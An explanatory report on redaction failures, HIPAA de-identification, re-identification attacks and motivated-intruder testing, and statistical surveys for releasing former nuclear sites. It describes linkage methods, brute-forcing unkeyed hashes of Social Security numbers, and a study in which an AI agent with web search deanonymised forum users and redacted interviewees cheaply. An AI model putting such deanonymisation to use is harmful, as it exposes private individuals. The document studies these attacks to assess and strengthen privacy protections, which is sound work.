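The NSA's guidance for Word documents, as Bland and colleagues summarise it, is to replace the sensitive words in the original with something meaningless, such as "REDACTED", before making the PDF. This removes the letters, and both the width of the gap and the shifts Word calculates then depend on the replacement. Bland and colleagues consider this probably the only perfectly secure method. It doesn't remove names that the redactor overlooked or clues in the next sentence. It also requires the original Word file and permission to change it, and some legal rules forbid altering a document's layout. In that case, Bland and colleagues suggest blacking out the whole line if possible, so that the reader has many more words to guess.

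Flattening means turning the page into a picture after drawing the boxes. The picture holds no text to copy, but the gaps remain, and their widths can help identify the hidden names. Bland and colleagues tried 235,560 names in each of ten places in court documents. Measured exactly, the names produced about 2,017 different widths, or roughly 117 names per width. In a picture with 300 dots per inch, they produced only 252, or roughly 935 names per width. This makes a name harder to identify, although the researchers warn that the exact shading of the dots could reveal more than this estimate allows. Flattening also makes the document unsearchable. Running text recognition on the finished picture fixes this safely, but running it first and redacting afterwards can bring the old problems back.

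Printing a document and scanning it also flattens it, because no digital text survives. Daring Fireball's *Trump Justice Department Dopes Made the Rookiest of Rookie Mistakes* (2025) reports that the Justice Department printed the Mueller report on Russian interference, redacted it in ink and scanned every page before releasing it. The ink still has to cover the words. Kaur reports that Sony revealed confidential details of its PlayStation business in 2023 because someone had redacted documents with a black marker pen.

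Re-exporting a document writes a new file instead of adding changes to the old one. This can remove earlier versions, comments and hidden metadata, provided the software doesn't copy them into the new file. It does not help when a black box has been drawn over live text, since the new file may contain both the box and the text.

The last step is to inspect the file that will be released. The quickest test is to copy each black bar and paste it elsewhere, which would have caught the error in the Manafort filing in a few seconds. Finding old versions and metadata takes specialist software, preferably more than one program. Wyatt used two common tools to check the PDF version of the 4,085 Epstein files. One counted 209 files in version 1.3, while the other counted 3,817 because it ignored changes added at the end of the files. Even a thorough inspection of one file can't reveal what another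 release contains.

Looking at the page is no substitute for any of this. It can confirm that the words are hidden but not whether they have been removed, because a black bar looks the same with or without text under it. Manafort's lawyers could have proofread their filing repeatedly without noticing anything wrong. A correct redaction can also be mistaken for a faulty one. Wyatt found that a Guardian article about recoverable text in the Epstein files used as its main picture a page that the department had redacted correctly.

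## Expert determination that health data no longer identifies people

A medical record can still identify a patient after the name is removed, because only one person may match the date of birth and postcode. American hospitals face this problem when they share records for research. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law, restricts what hospitals and insurers may do with information that identifies patients. Those restrictions end once the data meets the rule's standard for no longer identifying anyone.

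The rule offers two ways to meet the standard. Under safe harbor, the hospital removes a fixed list of details. Under expert determination, a specialist judges that the risk of someone identifying a patient is very small. The HHS Office for Civil Rights acknowledges in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) that neither method brings the risk to zero. The hospital can keep its original records, so the risk depends on how much a recipient can infer from the copy it releases.

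### Removing 18 identifiers

The safe harbor list, in section 164.514(b) of the rule, has 18 entries, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital must remove these details for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It may keep the year of birth or admission but not the day or month, and it must group all ages over 89 as "90 or older". It must remove any place smaller than a state, but it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the American postcode) if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. The last entry covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

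The hospital must also remove parts of identifiers, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. It must then check whether the remaining details reveal more in combination. In an example from HHS, a patient born in 1910 received treatment in 2010. Together, those years show that the patient was about 100, so the hospital must give the year of birth as "on or before 1920".

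Safe harbor's second condition is that the hospital must not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone. A hospital would fail this condition if it knew that a record gave the patient's occupation as "former president of the State University", or that a patient's unusually large multiple birth had been in the news. However, HHS does not consider having read studies of how people re-identify patients enough to count as actual knowledge. A hospital that never looks for unusual clues may therefore qualify more easily than one that looks and finds them.

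Doctors' notes are harder to de-identify than database columns because a name can appear anywhere in them. Software can help, but its results vary widely. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which one trained model found 39% of the names and dictionary-based tools found 97%, which would still leave 30 of every 1,000 names in the notes.

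### What the rule leaves to the expert

Expert determination requires someone with suitable knowledge and experience to conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that "an anticipated recipient" could identify a patient using the data alone or with "other reasonably available information". The expert must also document the methods and results that justify this conclusion.

Neither the rule nor HHS sets a numerical threshold for a "very small" risk. Network for Public Health Law (2020) says the expert's role includes setting the threshold. One expert might accept a 1 in 11 chance of identification and another might require 1 in 20 or lower, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the same data. Experts need no licence or particular degree, but HHS would review their training and experience if it investigated.

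The risk also depends on who receives the data. A table might reveal little to a university laboratory with no list of names, but much more to an employer who can compare it with personnel files. Once the data counts as de-identified, the Privacy Rule doesn't stop the laboratory from passing the table on, so an expert who considers only the first recipient could underestimate the risk.

### Working through a data set

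A hospital might want to give a university its patients' dates of birth, sexes, ZIP codes, blood glucose readings and diagnoses. HHS describes how experts usually assess such data, but does not prescribe a procedure.

The expert first assesses three properties of each field. Replicability is how consistently a value recurs for the same person. A date of birth never changes, whereas blood glucose varies from test to test. Availability is whether an outsider can find the value with a name in another source. Birth and marriage registers often contain names and dates of birth, but laboratory results seldom leave the health system with a name attached. Distinguishability is how far the value narrows down whose record it could be. A field poses the most risk when it is high on all three. A blood glucose reading may be very distinctive but still pose little risk, because few outsiders have anything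 to match it with.

Fields that seem harmless separately can identify someone in combination. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for over half of US residents. If the birth date is cut to the year and the ZIP code to its first three digits, the share falls to about 0.04%, which is still more than 100,000 people. Safe harbor allows roughly this second combination, with extra protection for the very old and for people in sparsely populated areas.

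Next, the expert considers how an attacker might identify the people in the records. The attacker needs a distinctive record, another source that contains names, and some way of matching the two. In an HHS example, a table lists a 21-year-old woman with influenza and a 15-year-old boy with diabetes. The woman's age, sex and ZIP code match one entry in the voter register, which gives her name. The boy is too young to vote, so he isn't in the register, but a school might have a list that includes him. When HHS wrote its guidance, the register was free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same table might have been riskier in North Carolina.

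Suppose the data includes one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. An attacker with a list of all five would have a 20% chance of picking the right one. If the expert can't find out how many such men live there, HHS suggests that she assume he is the only one, in which case she may recommend removing his record. The record might have been safe to release, but removing it protects the patient.

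If the risk is too high, the expert has three main ways to reduce it:

- Suppression removes a value, a whole record or a whole column, for example by deleting the ZIP codes.
- Generalisation makes a value less precise, for example by turning an age of 36 into "35 to 44".
- Perturbation replaces a value with a different one that is just as precise, for example by reporting an age of 36 as 34. It aims to keep statistics such as the average roughly right.

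Researchers may also need to know which records belong to the same patient. The hospital could replace each Social Security number with a code calculated by a hash function, a formula that is very hard to reverse. But there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so if the formula used no secret key, an attacker could calculate the code for every number and find the one that matches a patient's code. With expert determination, HHS allows codes calculated with a secret key, provided the hospital doesn't disclose the key.

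After making the changes, the expert measures the risk again. She and the hospital may go through several rounds, because each change makes the data less useful and the hospital may prefer to lose a different detail. They can consider usefulness when choosing between methods, but the remaining risk must still be very small. The expert then writes up her methods and results, which HHS can ask to see.

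### k-anonymity

One common measure of the remaining risk is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others in the fields that a recipient could use to identify someone. HHS illustrates this with four patients:

| Original age | Original sex | Original ZIP | Released age | Released ZIP | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Male | 00000 | Under 30 | 0000* | Diabetes |
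| 21 | Female | 00001 | Under 30 | 0000* | Influenza |
| 36 | Male | 10000 | Over 30 | 1000* | Broken arm |
| 91 | Female | 10001 | Over 30 | 1000* | Acid reflux |

The released version omits sex, so the first two patients look alike, as do the last two. The smallest group has two people, so k is 2. Someone who knows that the 15-year-old is in the table has a 50% chance of picking his record.

Suppose a hospital releases 50 records, which form groups of 11, 14 and 25. Here k is 11, so the highest chance of picking the right record is 1/11, or about 9%. The average chance is 6%, because an attacker who made one guess for each of the 50 patients would expect one correct guess per group, or three in all. HHS does not set a minimum k, because the right value depends on the recipient.

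The 9% holds only if the attacker knows nothing beyond the fields the expert considered. Say a man knows that his neighbour is in the group of 11 and that she broke her arm. If only one record in the group mentions a broken arm, he knows it is hers and can read the rest of it. An attacker who doesn't know whether she is in the data would find it harder to identify her record.

k-anonymity also misses what a whole group has in common. If all 11 patients have HIV, the man learns that his neighbour has HIV without working out which record is hers. If ten of them do, he can be about 91% sure. A larger group doesn't help if everyone in it has the same diagnosis, so the expert also has to check how varied the diagnoses are. She could merge the group of 11 with the group of 14. If nobody in the second group has HIV, the man's estimate drops to 11 in 25, or 44%, but researchers get less precise data.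 The rule's wording concerns identifying a person, which makes this problem easy to overlook, although HHS does mention that someone might infer sensitive knowledge.

Two tables that are each safe to release can also make people identifiable when combined. HHS describes a hospital that releases one table with detailed locations and five-year age bands, and another with broad locations and ages in days. Anyone who could match the records in the two tables would have both the detailed location and the exact age. The expert therefore has to consider earlier releases as well as the new one.

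### When a determination expires

The Privacy Rule doesn't require an expiry date for the expert's determination, but some experts set one because the risk of identifying people can rise after the data is released. Computers become more powerful, and new sources of names appear. The expert estimates how quickly this will happen and chooses a period during which she considers the data reasonably protected.

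Say a hospital sends a university one file a month under a determination that lasts two years. When the determination expires, the university has 24 files. Before sending the 25th, the hospital needs an expert to decide whether future files require more protection. The university keeps the first 24. According to HHS, the expiry doesn't imply that they are no longer sufficiently protected.

The earlier files may well still be safe. But anyone with the university's copies can use the same new computers and registers that led the expert to set a time limit. If the hospital wants the right to have those copies deleted, it should put that right in a contract before sending them.

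HHS's guidance has hardly changed since 2012. The department last reviewed the page in February 2025 but kept the old text, including estimates of uniqueness from 2007 and earlier. In November 2026 it finalised a revision of the Privacy Rule that takes effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, the revision mainly covers patients' access to their records, the coordination of care and privacy notices. The two routes to de-identification appear to be unchanged.

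The Justice Department limits some transfers of health data that HIPAA no longer protects. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Health Data Affected By New National Security Restrictions* (2025) explains that the department's new data security programme restricts sending Americans' health data in bulk to certain foreign countries and entities, even after de-identification.

### Relying on one expert

A hospital that wants to release its data can choose and pay the expert who decides whether it may. The expert sets the limit and then judges whether the data meets it. The rule doesn't require an independent expert, a published analysis, or a second opinion. In ISO/IEC's terms, an expert the hospital hires and controls provides a first-party attestation, however skilled she is. Patients can't easily tell whether she was careful.

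Defenders of expert determination can reply that context matters more than any fixed list. Safe harbor removes exact admission dates even if the recipient has nothing to match them with, and losing those dates could ruin a study of how quickly a treatment works. It can also leave in a rare diagnosis that many local people know about, if the hospital doesn't know that they do. HHS similarly says that a numerical risk limit that suits one data set and recipient may not suit another. Rosati, a health lawyer, recommends expert determination for a more practical reason in *Legal Compliance and Good Data Stewardship in Data Sharing Plans*. She considers it the best way to comply with several sets of legal standards that are inconsistent and still changing.

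The point about context is a good reason to use judgment, but not to let the hospital choose the expert or to keep the expert's reasoning private. An expert could usually publish her risk limit, the attacker she had in mind and the size of the smallest group without exposing any patient. Other specialists could then challenge her assumptions, and a second expert could try to identify patients before the data is released.

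Rosati also recommends contracts that limit how recipients use the data and whether they can pass it on. She cites doubts about whether de-identification protects privacy well enough and the absence of a federal law against re-identifying people. HHS lets experts consider such agreements as a way to reduce risk, but not as a substitute for the analysis. A contract binds only the people who sign it, so it gives little protection against someone who finds a leaked copy.

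## Re-identification attacks and the motivated-intruder test

An expert who determines that data no longer identifies patients is predicting what other people could do with it. One way to test that prediction is to have someone try to identify people in the data. Researchers have tried this with film ratings, medical records, surveys and census tables, and their published success rates range from about 1 in 7,700 to nearly everyone. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

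### Matching two datasets

Most attacks use linkage, which means matching records without names to a source that has names, such as the voter register in HHS's example, but even a unique match can be wrong.

Suppose a gym publishes its members' visits without names but with their birth dates and postcodes, and a running club lists its members' names, birth dates and postcodes. An attacker compares the two lists and finds one gym record and one runner with the same postcode and the birth date 3 March 1981. She now probably knows how often that runner goes to the gym, though the gym record might belong to a neighbour with the same birth date who isn't in the running club.

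In the best-known result on linkage, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). HHS's guidance is more cautious and cites estimates of "over half". Both figures measure how many people have a unique combination of these details, not how many have been identified. To name them all, an attacker would need a list of the whole population with those three details.

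Attackers can also use details that don't look like identifiers. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers for a $1 million contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and altered some of the ratings and dates. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) still identified subscribers by comparing the ratings with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. Their method tolerates mistakes, so altering a few ratings gave little protection.

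*End User Licence to Open Government Data?* (Elliot, Mackey and colleagues, 2016) reports that an attacker who knows eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within 14 days can pick out a unique record 99% of the time. With two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, the figure is 68%. These figures assume that the attacker already has the ratings she needs. When Narayanan and Shmatikov instead used real reviews by a few dozen people, they identified two subscribers, according to *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013).

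The highest figure is also an estimate of this kind. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This is less surprising given that 15 attributes with only four possible values each allow 4¹⁵ combinations, about 1.07 billion, or roughly three for every American.

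Rocher and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates whether a match is right even if the dataset covers only part of the population. They tested it on 210 populations, where its AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. An AUC of 0.84 means that, given one person who is unique and one who isn't, the model ranks the unique person higher 84% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The model seems to identify unique people well, but an attacker can only exploit this if the dataset records the 15 facts in the same way and she knows all of them about her target, which an insurer might but a stranger usually won't.

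### Why the measured rates differ

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) examined attacks that people had carried out. Elliot and colleagues report in their summary of the review that attackers re-identified about a quarter of the records on average, but most of the studies were small and used data that met no existing standard. According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, only six attacks involved health data, and only one of those used data de-identified to a standard. That attack re-identified about 1 record in 7,700 (0.013%).

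This is encouraging for standards such as HIPAA's, but a single study is weak evidence for a rule that covers a whole country's medical records. In a 2015 *Correction*, El Emam and colleagues disclosed that they all did consulting work on de-identification and that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics. They had a commercial interest in the answer, though their count of studies may be sound.

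A standard can greatly reduce re-identification by removing the fields that attackers rely on. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* describes an algorithm that used demographic details and physical activity records from a 2003–2004 American health survey to match adults' data from some days of the week to their data from other days. It matched 94.9% of the adults, but only 32.0% when age and sex were the only demographic details. Even the lower figure overstates the danger from a stranger, who would first need a second set of activity records with names on it.

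Re-identification rates also depend on whether anyone checks the matches. If an attacker claims 100 matches and 20 are correct, she can report either 100 identifications or 20. Elliot and colleagues describe a 1998 study that linked British census records to a survey and found some correct matches, but so many false ones that an attacker couldn't have told them apart.

Finally, someone who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the population. Suppose a survey covers 1% of a region, and only one record describes a 52-year-old female vet with three children. If four such women live in the region, an attacker who starts from that record has a 1 in 4 chance of naming the right one. In general, if F people in the population share the record's details, the attacker's chance is 1/F.

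The chance rises to 1/f if the intruder knows that the target took part, which statisticians call response knowledge. For example, a man who knows that his neighbour, the vet, answered the survey can ignore the other three women, because the only matching record must be hers.

The organisation releasing the data can count f, but it usually has to estimate F. *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets* describes how to check such estimates by drawing samples from datasets that stand in for the whole population and comparing each estimate with the actual number of records an attacker could match with certainty.

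### The motivated-intruder test

British law treats data as anonymous if no means "reasonably likely" to be used would identify the people in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies this standard by asking whether a motivated intruder, an imagined person who makes a serious effort to identify someone, could succeed.

A court case about abortion statistics strongly influenced the motivated-intruder test. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, asked the Department of Health for counts it had withheld because they were below ten. In 2011 the High Court found that the detailed statistics were not personal data. The department had no practical evidence that anyone could re-identify the women, and Tudor and colleagues describe this lack of evidence as key to the decision. The ICO cited the case when it recommended the test in 2012.

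The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes a reasonably competent intruder who can use the internet, libraries and public records, question people who know the target, or advertise for information. In the 2012 version, the intruder started with no prior knowledge and had no specialist hacking skills or equipment. Under the current guidance, organisations have to consider what a colleague or an estranged partner might already know and, if the data is valuable enough, allow for an intruder who uses specialist equipment or even commits crimes. The list of likely resources now includes AI chatbots.

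The guidance lets organisations ignore purely hypothetical routes to identification. They can also usually leave out doctors and financial advisers, whose professions require confidentiality, unless something might tempt them to break the rules. An educated guess doesn't count as identification, even if it is right, because the intruder needs "a degree of certainty". The ICO doesn't say how much certainty, so two organisations could run the same test and disagree about whether the intruder had succeeded. HHS similarly declines to put a number on "very small" risk.

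An organisation can run the test with its own staff, hire outsiders or do both. Outsiders may know about sources and techniques that the staff have missed. The organisation must document and justify its conclusion. It should reassess the risk when a new attack or a relevant new dataset appears, when the purpose of the data changes, and before it gives the data to anyone new.

In one of the ICO's examples, a researcher asks a public authority every year for statistics about the people in one of its programmes. The authority provides the statistics for the first three years but refuses in the fourth, because the programme has shrunk, a high-profile event has given people a reason to look for the participants, and the press has published more about them.

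### Testing census tables and surveys

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran a motivated-intruder test on tables from the 2011 census before publishing them. Some tables covered areas with as few as 40 households, so a count of one might reveal, say, the only young widower in a few streets. To prevent this, the ONS had swapped some households with similar ones in other places, so a reader who found a count of one could not be sure that the person lived there. The aim was "sufficient uncertainty", which Tudor and colleagues took to mean, at a minimum, that most claims of identification should be wrong.

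Eighteen people acted as intruders, all of them ONS staff or contractors with security clearance because the tables were still secret. Each chose an area and received the riskiest tables for it from a set of 89. Each also had a laptop with internet access, up to £50 for paid search sites, and about three and a half hours. They wrote down whom they had found and how confident they were, and the ONS compared their claims with scans of the original census forms.

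| Intruder's confidence | 0–19% | 20–39% | 40–59% | 60–79% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that were right | 0% | 11% | 38% | 67% | 47% |

The intruders made more than 50 claims, and about 45% were correct, so the tables passed. All but one of the claims were about people the intruders knew, and the exception was wrong. Some intruders failed to find themselves in the tables because they had forgotten what they wrote on the form.

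The ONS test is good evidence that a stranger would struggle to identify people. It is weaker evidence for relatives, since 61% of claims about the intruder or a family member were correct, compared with 36% for neighbours. However, someone who recognises a relative in a table may learn nothing new, and the ONS cared most about whether intruders could discover new facts. They rarely did, though some may not have looked for any. The researchers also acknowledge that 18 employees with one afternoon each are a limited sample of the public.

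The ONS protected the 2021 census more heavily. It swapped between 7% and 10% of households and slightly altered around 14% of the counts in a typical table. The ONS reported in 2024 that intruders in another round of testing knew about these protections but still made their claims with an average confidence of 74%. A confident mistake can also hurt someone, for example if a neighbour wrongly believes he has found out her religion. The ONS therefore sometimes removes small counts, even where a reader would probably misidentify the person.

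A test on two other ONS datasets went much worse. The Labour Force Survey and the Living Costs and Food Survey contain a row for each person, which gives an attacker more to match than a table of counts. Researchers could use the data under a licence that in practice forbade identifying anyone, and the ONS was considering publishing some data of this kind openly. Elliot and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows that a particular person took part. The ONS gave them names and addresses for 50 people in the first survey and only addresses for 50 in the second, and they spent about half a day searching for information on each.

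Using free or cheap public sources, the researchers matched six of the 50 people to exactly one record each in the Labour Force Survey, and all six matches were correct. After they bought consumer data for £1,200, they had 14 correct matches, which they report as 28%. In two of the 14, the right record was one of several candidates, so the number of correct matches to a single record rose from six to 12.

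In the other survey, most of the correct matches depended on a single column, a code describing the local area that an informed person can easily look up from a postcode. The team made two correct matches without the code, one of them with several candidates, and 18 with it, four of them with several candidates. Elliot and colleagues concluded that the licence restrictions were necessary and recommended a simulated attack before any decision to publish data about people openly.

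### What a failed attack shows

A sceptic can object that a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed. The Manchester University team that attacked the surveys didn't telephone anyone, create fake social media accounts or visit people's homes, because that would have been unethical. A stalker might do all three and spend weeks on one person. Running more attempts doesn't solve this. If 50 independent attempts fail, the true success rate p is probably below about 6%, since (1 − p)⁵⁰ falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. But that limit applies only to similar attempts on similar people, and an attacker with a better list might succeed more often.

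The claim that people in a dataset can't be identified is untestable until somebody defines the attacker. An organisation can't rule out every future attempt, but it can check whether a competent stranger with internet access, £50 and an afternoon can identify them. Critics can then dispute the budget or the time limit, and someone can repeat the test with more money or time.

Defined tests also find problems in time to fix them. Tudor and colleagues describe a test in which students matched Ministry of Justice data on reoffending to an offender named on a local news website. The ministry made the data less detailed before releasing it.

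I find no need to choose between the two.

The reply works if the certificate specifies which attacker the organisation assumed, what that attacker could use and when the test took place. The sceptic's objection still applies to a bare statement that the data is anonymous.

### Language models as intruders

The date of a test matters because attacks improve after the data is released. Until recently, identifying someone from ordinary writing took a skilled person hours of searching. Lermen and colleagues used language models to do this.

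The researchers collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so that the agent's answers could be checked. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and personal links, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

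In a second experiment, the models compared each user with a large set of candidate profiles, shortlisted the most similar and reasoned about which was the best match. When set so that 99% of its guesses were right, the system identified 45.1% of the Hacker News users, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method. On a harder task, linking the same person's posts in different film discussion groups on Reddit, the new method identified 2.8% of users and the older one identified none.

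These rates probably overstate the risk to people who are trying to hide. Someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't being careful about anonymity, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such users are probably easier to identify. In the second experiment, the right person was also always among the candidates.

Lermen and colleagues' test on published interviews is closer to a real release. The AI company Anthropic had interviewed 125 scientists about how they used AI and partially redacted the transcripts before publishing them. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and it named 11. The team checked the names by hand and judged nine to be correct, but could not confirm them with certainty.

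The models mostly use clues that a good investigator would also notice, so the main change is that searching is cheaper. Elliot and colleagues' searchers spent half a day on each person. With a model, at $1 to $4 per person, an attacker could try 10,000 people for $10,000 to $40,000, without a particular reason to target any of them. An organisation that relied on nobody being motivated enough to search has much less protection than it did, and the ICO's reasonably competent intruder can now do work that used to require an expert. Rerunning the test on data that is already public may reveal the problem, but the ICO warns that retracting the data is almost impossible.

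Easier searching weakens some protections more than others. Lermen and colleagues worked from people's own posts, which contained true details about their jobs and interests. In a census table with swapped households, some details are false for the area the table covers, so a model that reasons well from them may still confidently name the wrong person.

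## Statistical surveys that release former nuclear sites

A former nuclear site can't reach zero radioactivity, because ordinary soil and concrete are slightly radioactive, so someone has to decide how much of the old contamination can stay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, sets a numerical limit, whereas HHS never put a number on a "very small" risk of identifying a patient. Under the NRC's rule, an owner can release a site for unrestricted use, such as housing, if the remaining contamination would give the average member of the most exposed group a radiation dose of no more than 25 millirem a year. The owner must also reduce the dose further where that is reasonably achievable. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

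Nobody can measure this dose directly because the people who would receive it haven't moved in yet, so the owner uses a model to convert the dose into a concentration that an instrument can measure. The owner then surveys the site against that concentration.

### From a dose to a concentration

The modeller imagines a future occupant, for example a family that builds a house on the land, eats vegetables from the garden and drinks from a well. Software such as RESRAD, a set of American computer models, adds up the dose from the ground, dust, food and water. The dose is proportional to the concentration, so the modeller can find the concentration limit by division. If each becquerel (one radioactive decay per second) of cobalt-60 per kilogram of soil would give the family 0.18 millirem a year, then 25 millirem a year corresponds to 25 / 0.18, or about 140 becquerels per kilogram. Surveyors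 call this limit the derived concentration guideline level, or DCGL.

If the soil also contains caesium-137, the combined dose from the two substances has to stay within the 25 millirem limit. Cobalt-60 at 70 becquerels per kilogram of soil accounts for half of that limit, so the caesium can reach at most half of its own DCGL.

The DCGL depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about the family that will live on the site. If the modeller leaves out a vegetable garden, the limit goes up, and no soil survey can show whether the next owners will grow vegetables.

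The NRC's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026) explains how to do the survey. The commission wrote it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Departments of Energy and Defense. The agencies published the final Revision 2 in July 2026, almost 26 years after Revision 1. When they released a draft for comment in June 2021, EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM) Revision 2 Factsheet* (2021) said the revision aimed to update the science, clarify the methods and apply lessons from over 20 years of use.

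MARSSIM covers only building surfaces and surface soil. A site could pass with a leaking drum buried several metres down, so the owner has to investigate deep soil and groundwater separately.

### Dividing up the site

The draft of Revision 2 included NRC's *Example of MARSSIM Applied to a Final Status Survey* (2020), which describes a factory that made small radioactive sources for classrooms and instruments from 1978 to 1993. Only one of the materials it used, cobalt-60, had a half-life longer than 60 days. The others had decayed for more than 15 half-lives, leaving less than 1 part in 32,000, so the surveyors could concentrate on cobalt-60.

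Surveyors sort the areas of a site into three classes by how much contamination they expect. Class 1 areas are the most likely to have contamination above the DCGL, and they include places the owner has just cleaned. Class 2 areas may have some contamination, but probably below the DCGL, and Class 3 areas should have little or none. In the factory, the workshop's floor and lower walls are Class 1, its upper walls and ceiling are Class 2, and the offices and lawn are Class 3.

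This sorting works like a declaration because it relies on operating records and earlier surveys. If a worker spilled cobalt on the lawn and nobody recorded it, the lawn will get the least thorough survey on the site.

The surveyors then divide each class into survey units, which pass or fail as a whole. The workshop's floor and lower walls form four units of 140 square metres each. The manual recommends at most 100 square metres for a Class 1 unit indoors, but the planners accepted larger units because their instruments were sensitive enough to find contamination between measurements spaced further apart.

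Inside the workshop, the detector counts all beta radiation, including what the concrete gives off naturally. The surveyors therefore take the same measurements in a similar building next door, which serves as a reference area. They need one reference area for concrete and another for drywall, because the two materials have different natural levels. If the building next door were itself contaminated, the surveyors would overestimate the natural level and the workshop would look cleaner than it is. The lawn needs no reference area, because cobalt-60 does not occur naturally and a laboratory can measure it separately from everything else in the soil.

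The surveyors also have to choose where to measure. A surveyor who picks his own spots may avoid the dirty corners, even without meaning to. In the example, an unbiased third party supplies two random numbers that fix the first point, and the rest follow on a triangular grid. For an area A and n measurements, the spacing is

L = √(A / (0.866 × n))

With 140 square metres and nine measurements, L is about 4.2 metres. The planners rounded this down to 4 metres, and ten points fitted inside the unit.

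### Presuming that the site is contaminated

The survey starts from the assumption, or null hypothesis, that the unit is still too contaminated to release, and the owner needs enough evidence to reject it. Under the opposite assumption, an owner could get a site released by taking very few samples, since so little data would rarely prove contamination.

The Sign test applies this rule by counting how many samples fall below the DCGL. If the median concentration were exactly at the DCGL, each sample would be equally likely to fall above or below it. Four samples would then all fall below it by chance 1 time in 16, or about 6%. If the regulator accepts only a 5% risk of releasing such a unit, four samples are not enough, even if all of them are far below the DCGL. With 15 samples, at least 12 must fall below the DCGL, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Requiring only 11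 would exceed the 5% limit, because 11 or more would fall below by chance about 6% of the time.

Before sampling, the planner chooses two error rates. The first, α, is the risk of releasing a unit whose typical level is at the limit, which is a false acceptance. The second, β, is the risk of failing a unit that is clean enough, which is a false rejection. The number of samples is

N = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (4(p − 0.5)²), where p = Φ(Δ/σ)

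Here Δ is the gap between the DCGL and a lower concentration at which the planner wants the unit to pass reliably, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurements. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so p is the chance that one sample from a unit at the lower concentration falls below the DCGL. The z values come from the same distribution, and z is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%.

Suppose the DCGL is 140 becquerels per kilogram, the owner expects the cleaned soil to contain about 100, and σ is 20. Then Δ is 40 and Δ/σ is 2, which makes p 0.977. With both error rates at 5%, the top of the fraction is 3.29², or 10.8, and the bottom is 4 × 0.477², or 0.91. The result is 11.9, so the planner needs 12 samples. If the soil is patchier and σ is 40, Δ/σ is 1, p falls to 0.841 and the number of samples rises to 24. The planner then adds 20% in case some samples are lost or spoiled, bringing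 the totals to 15 and 29.

The last row below comes from EPA's *Statistical Tables and Procedures*, an appendix to Revision 1:

| Δ/σ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the formula | 74 | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| With the 20% allowance | 89 | 29 | 15 | 14 |

An owner who cleans more thoroughly therefore needs fewer samples. If the soil in the first example contained 138 becquerels per kilogram instead of 100, Δ/σ would be 0.1 and the owner would need 2,048 samples to be reasonably sure of passing.

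If the planner guesses σ wrongly, the owner bears most of the consequences. When the soil is patchier than expected, a clean unit is more likely to fail, but a unit whose typical level is at the limit is no more likely to pass, because the surveyor still needs 12 out of 15 measurements to be below the limit.

The surveyor uses the Sign test for a substance like cobalt-60, which does not occur naturally in soil. When the measurements include natural radiation, as on the workshop's concrete, he uses the Wilcoxon rank sum test. He adds the DCGL to every measurement from the reference area to simulate an area contaminated exactly to the limit, then ranks the adjusted measurements together with those from the survey unit. The unit passes if enough of the high ranks belong to the adjusted reference measurements.

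In the NRC's example, Δ/σ for the concrete is 4, and the formula for this test gives 14.4 measurements, or 18 after the 20% allowance and rounding up. The surveyors take nine of these in the reference area and nine in the survey unit. All 12 concrete units can share the nine reference measurements, so the plan needs 117 measurements instead of 216.

### Finding a hot spot between the samples

These tests assess the typical level in a unit, so a unit can pass while one small patch is dangerous. Suppose 14 of 15 soil samples contain 10 becquerels per kilogram and the other contains 5,000. The unit easily passes the Sign test, although its average is 343, more than twice the DCGL.

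Samples can also miss a contaminated patch entirely. On a triangular grid with points 4 metres apart, a circular patch 2 metres across has a 77% chance of falling between them, according to the EPA tables. Placing the points 2 metres apart reduces the chance to about 9% but requires roughly four times as many samples.

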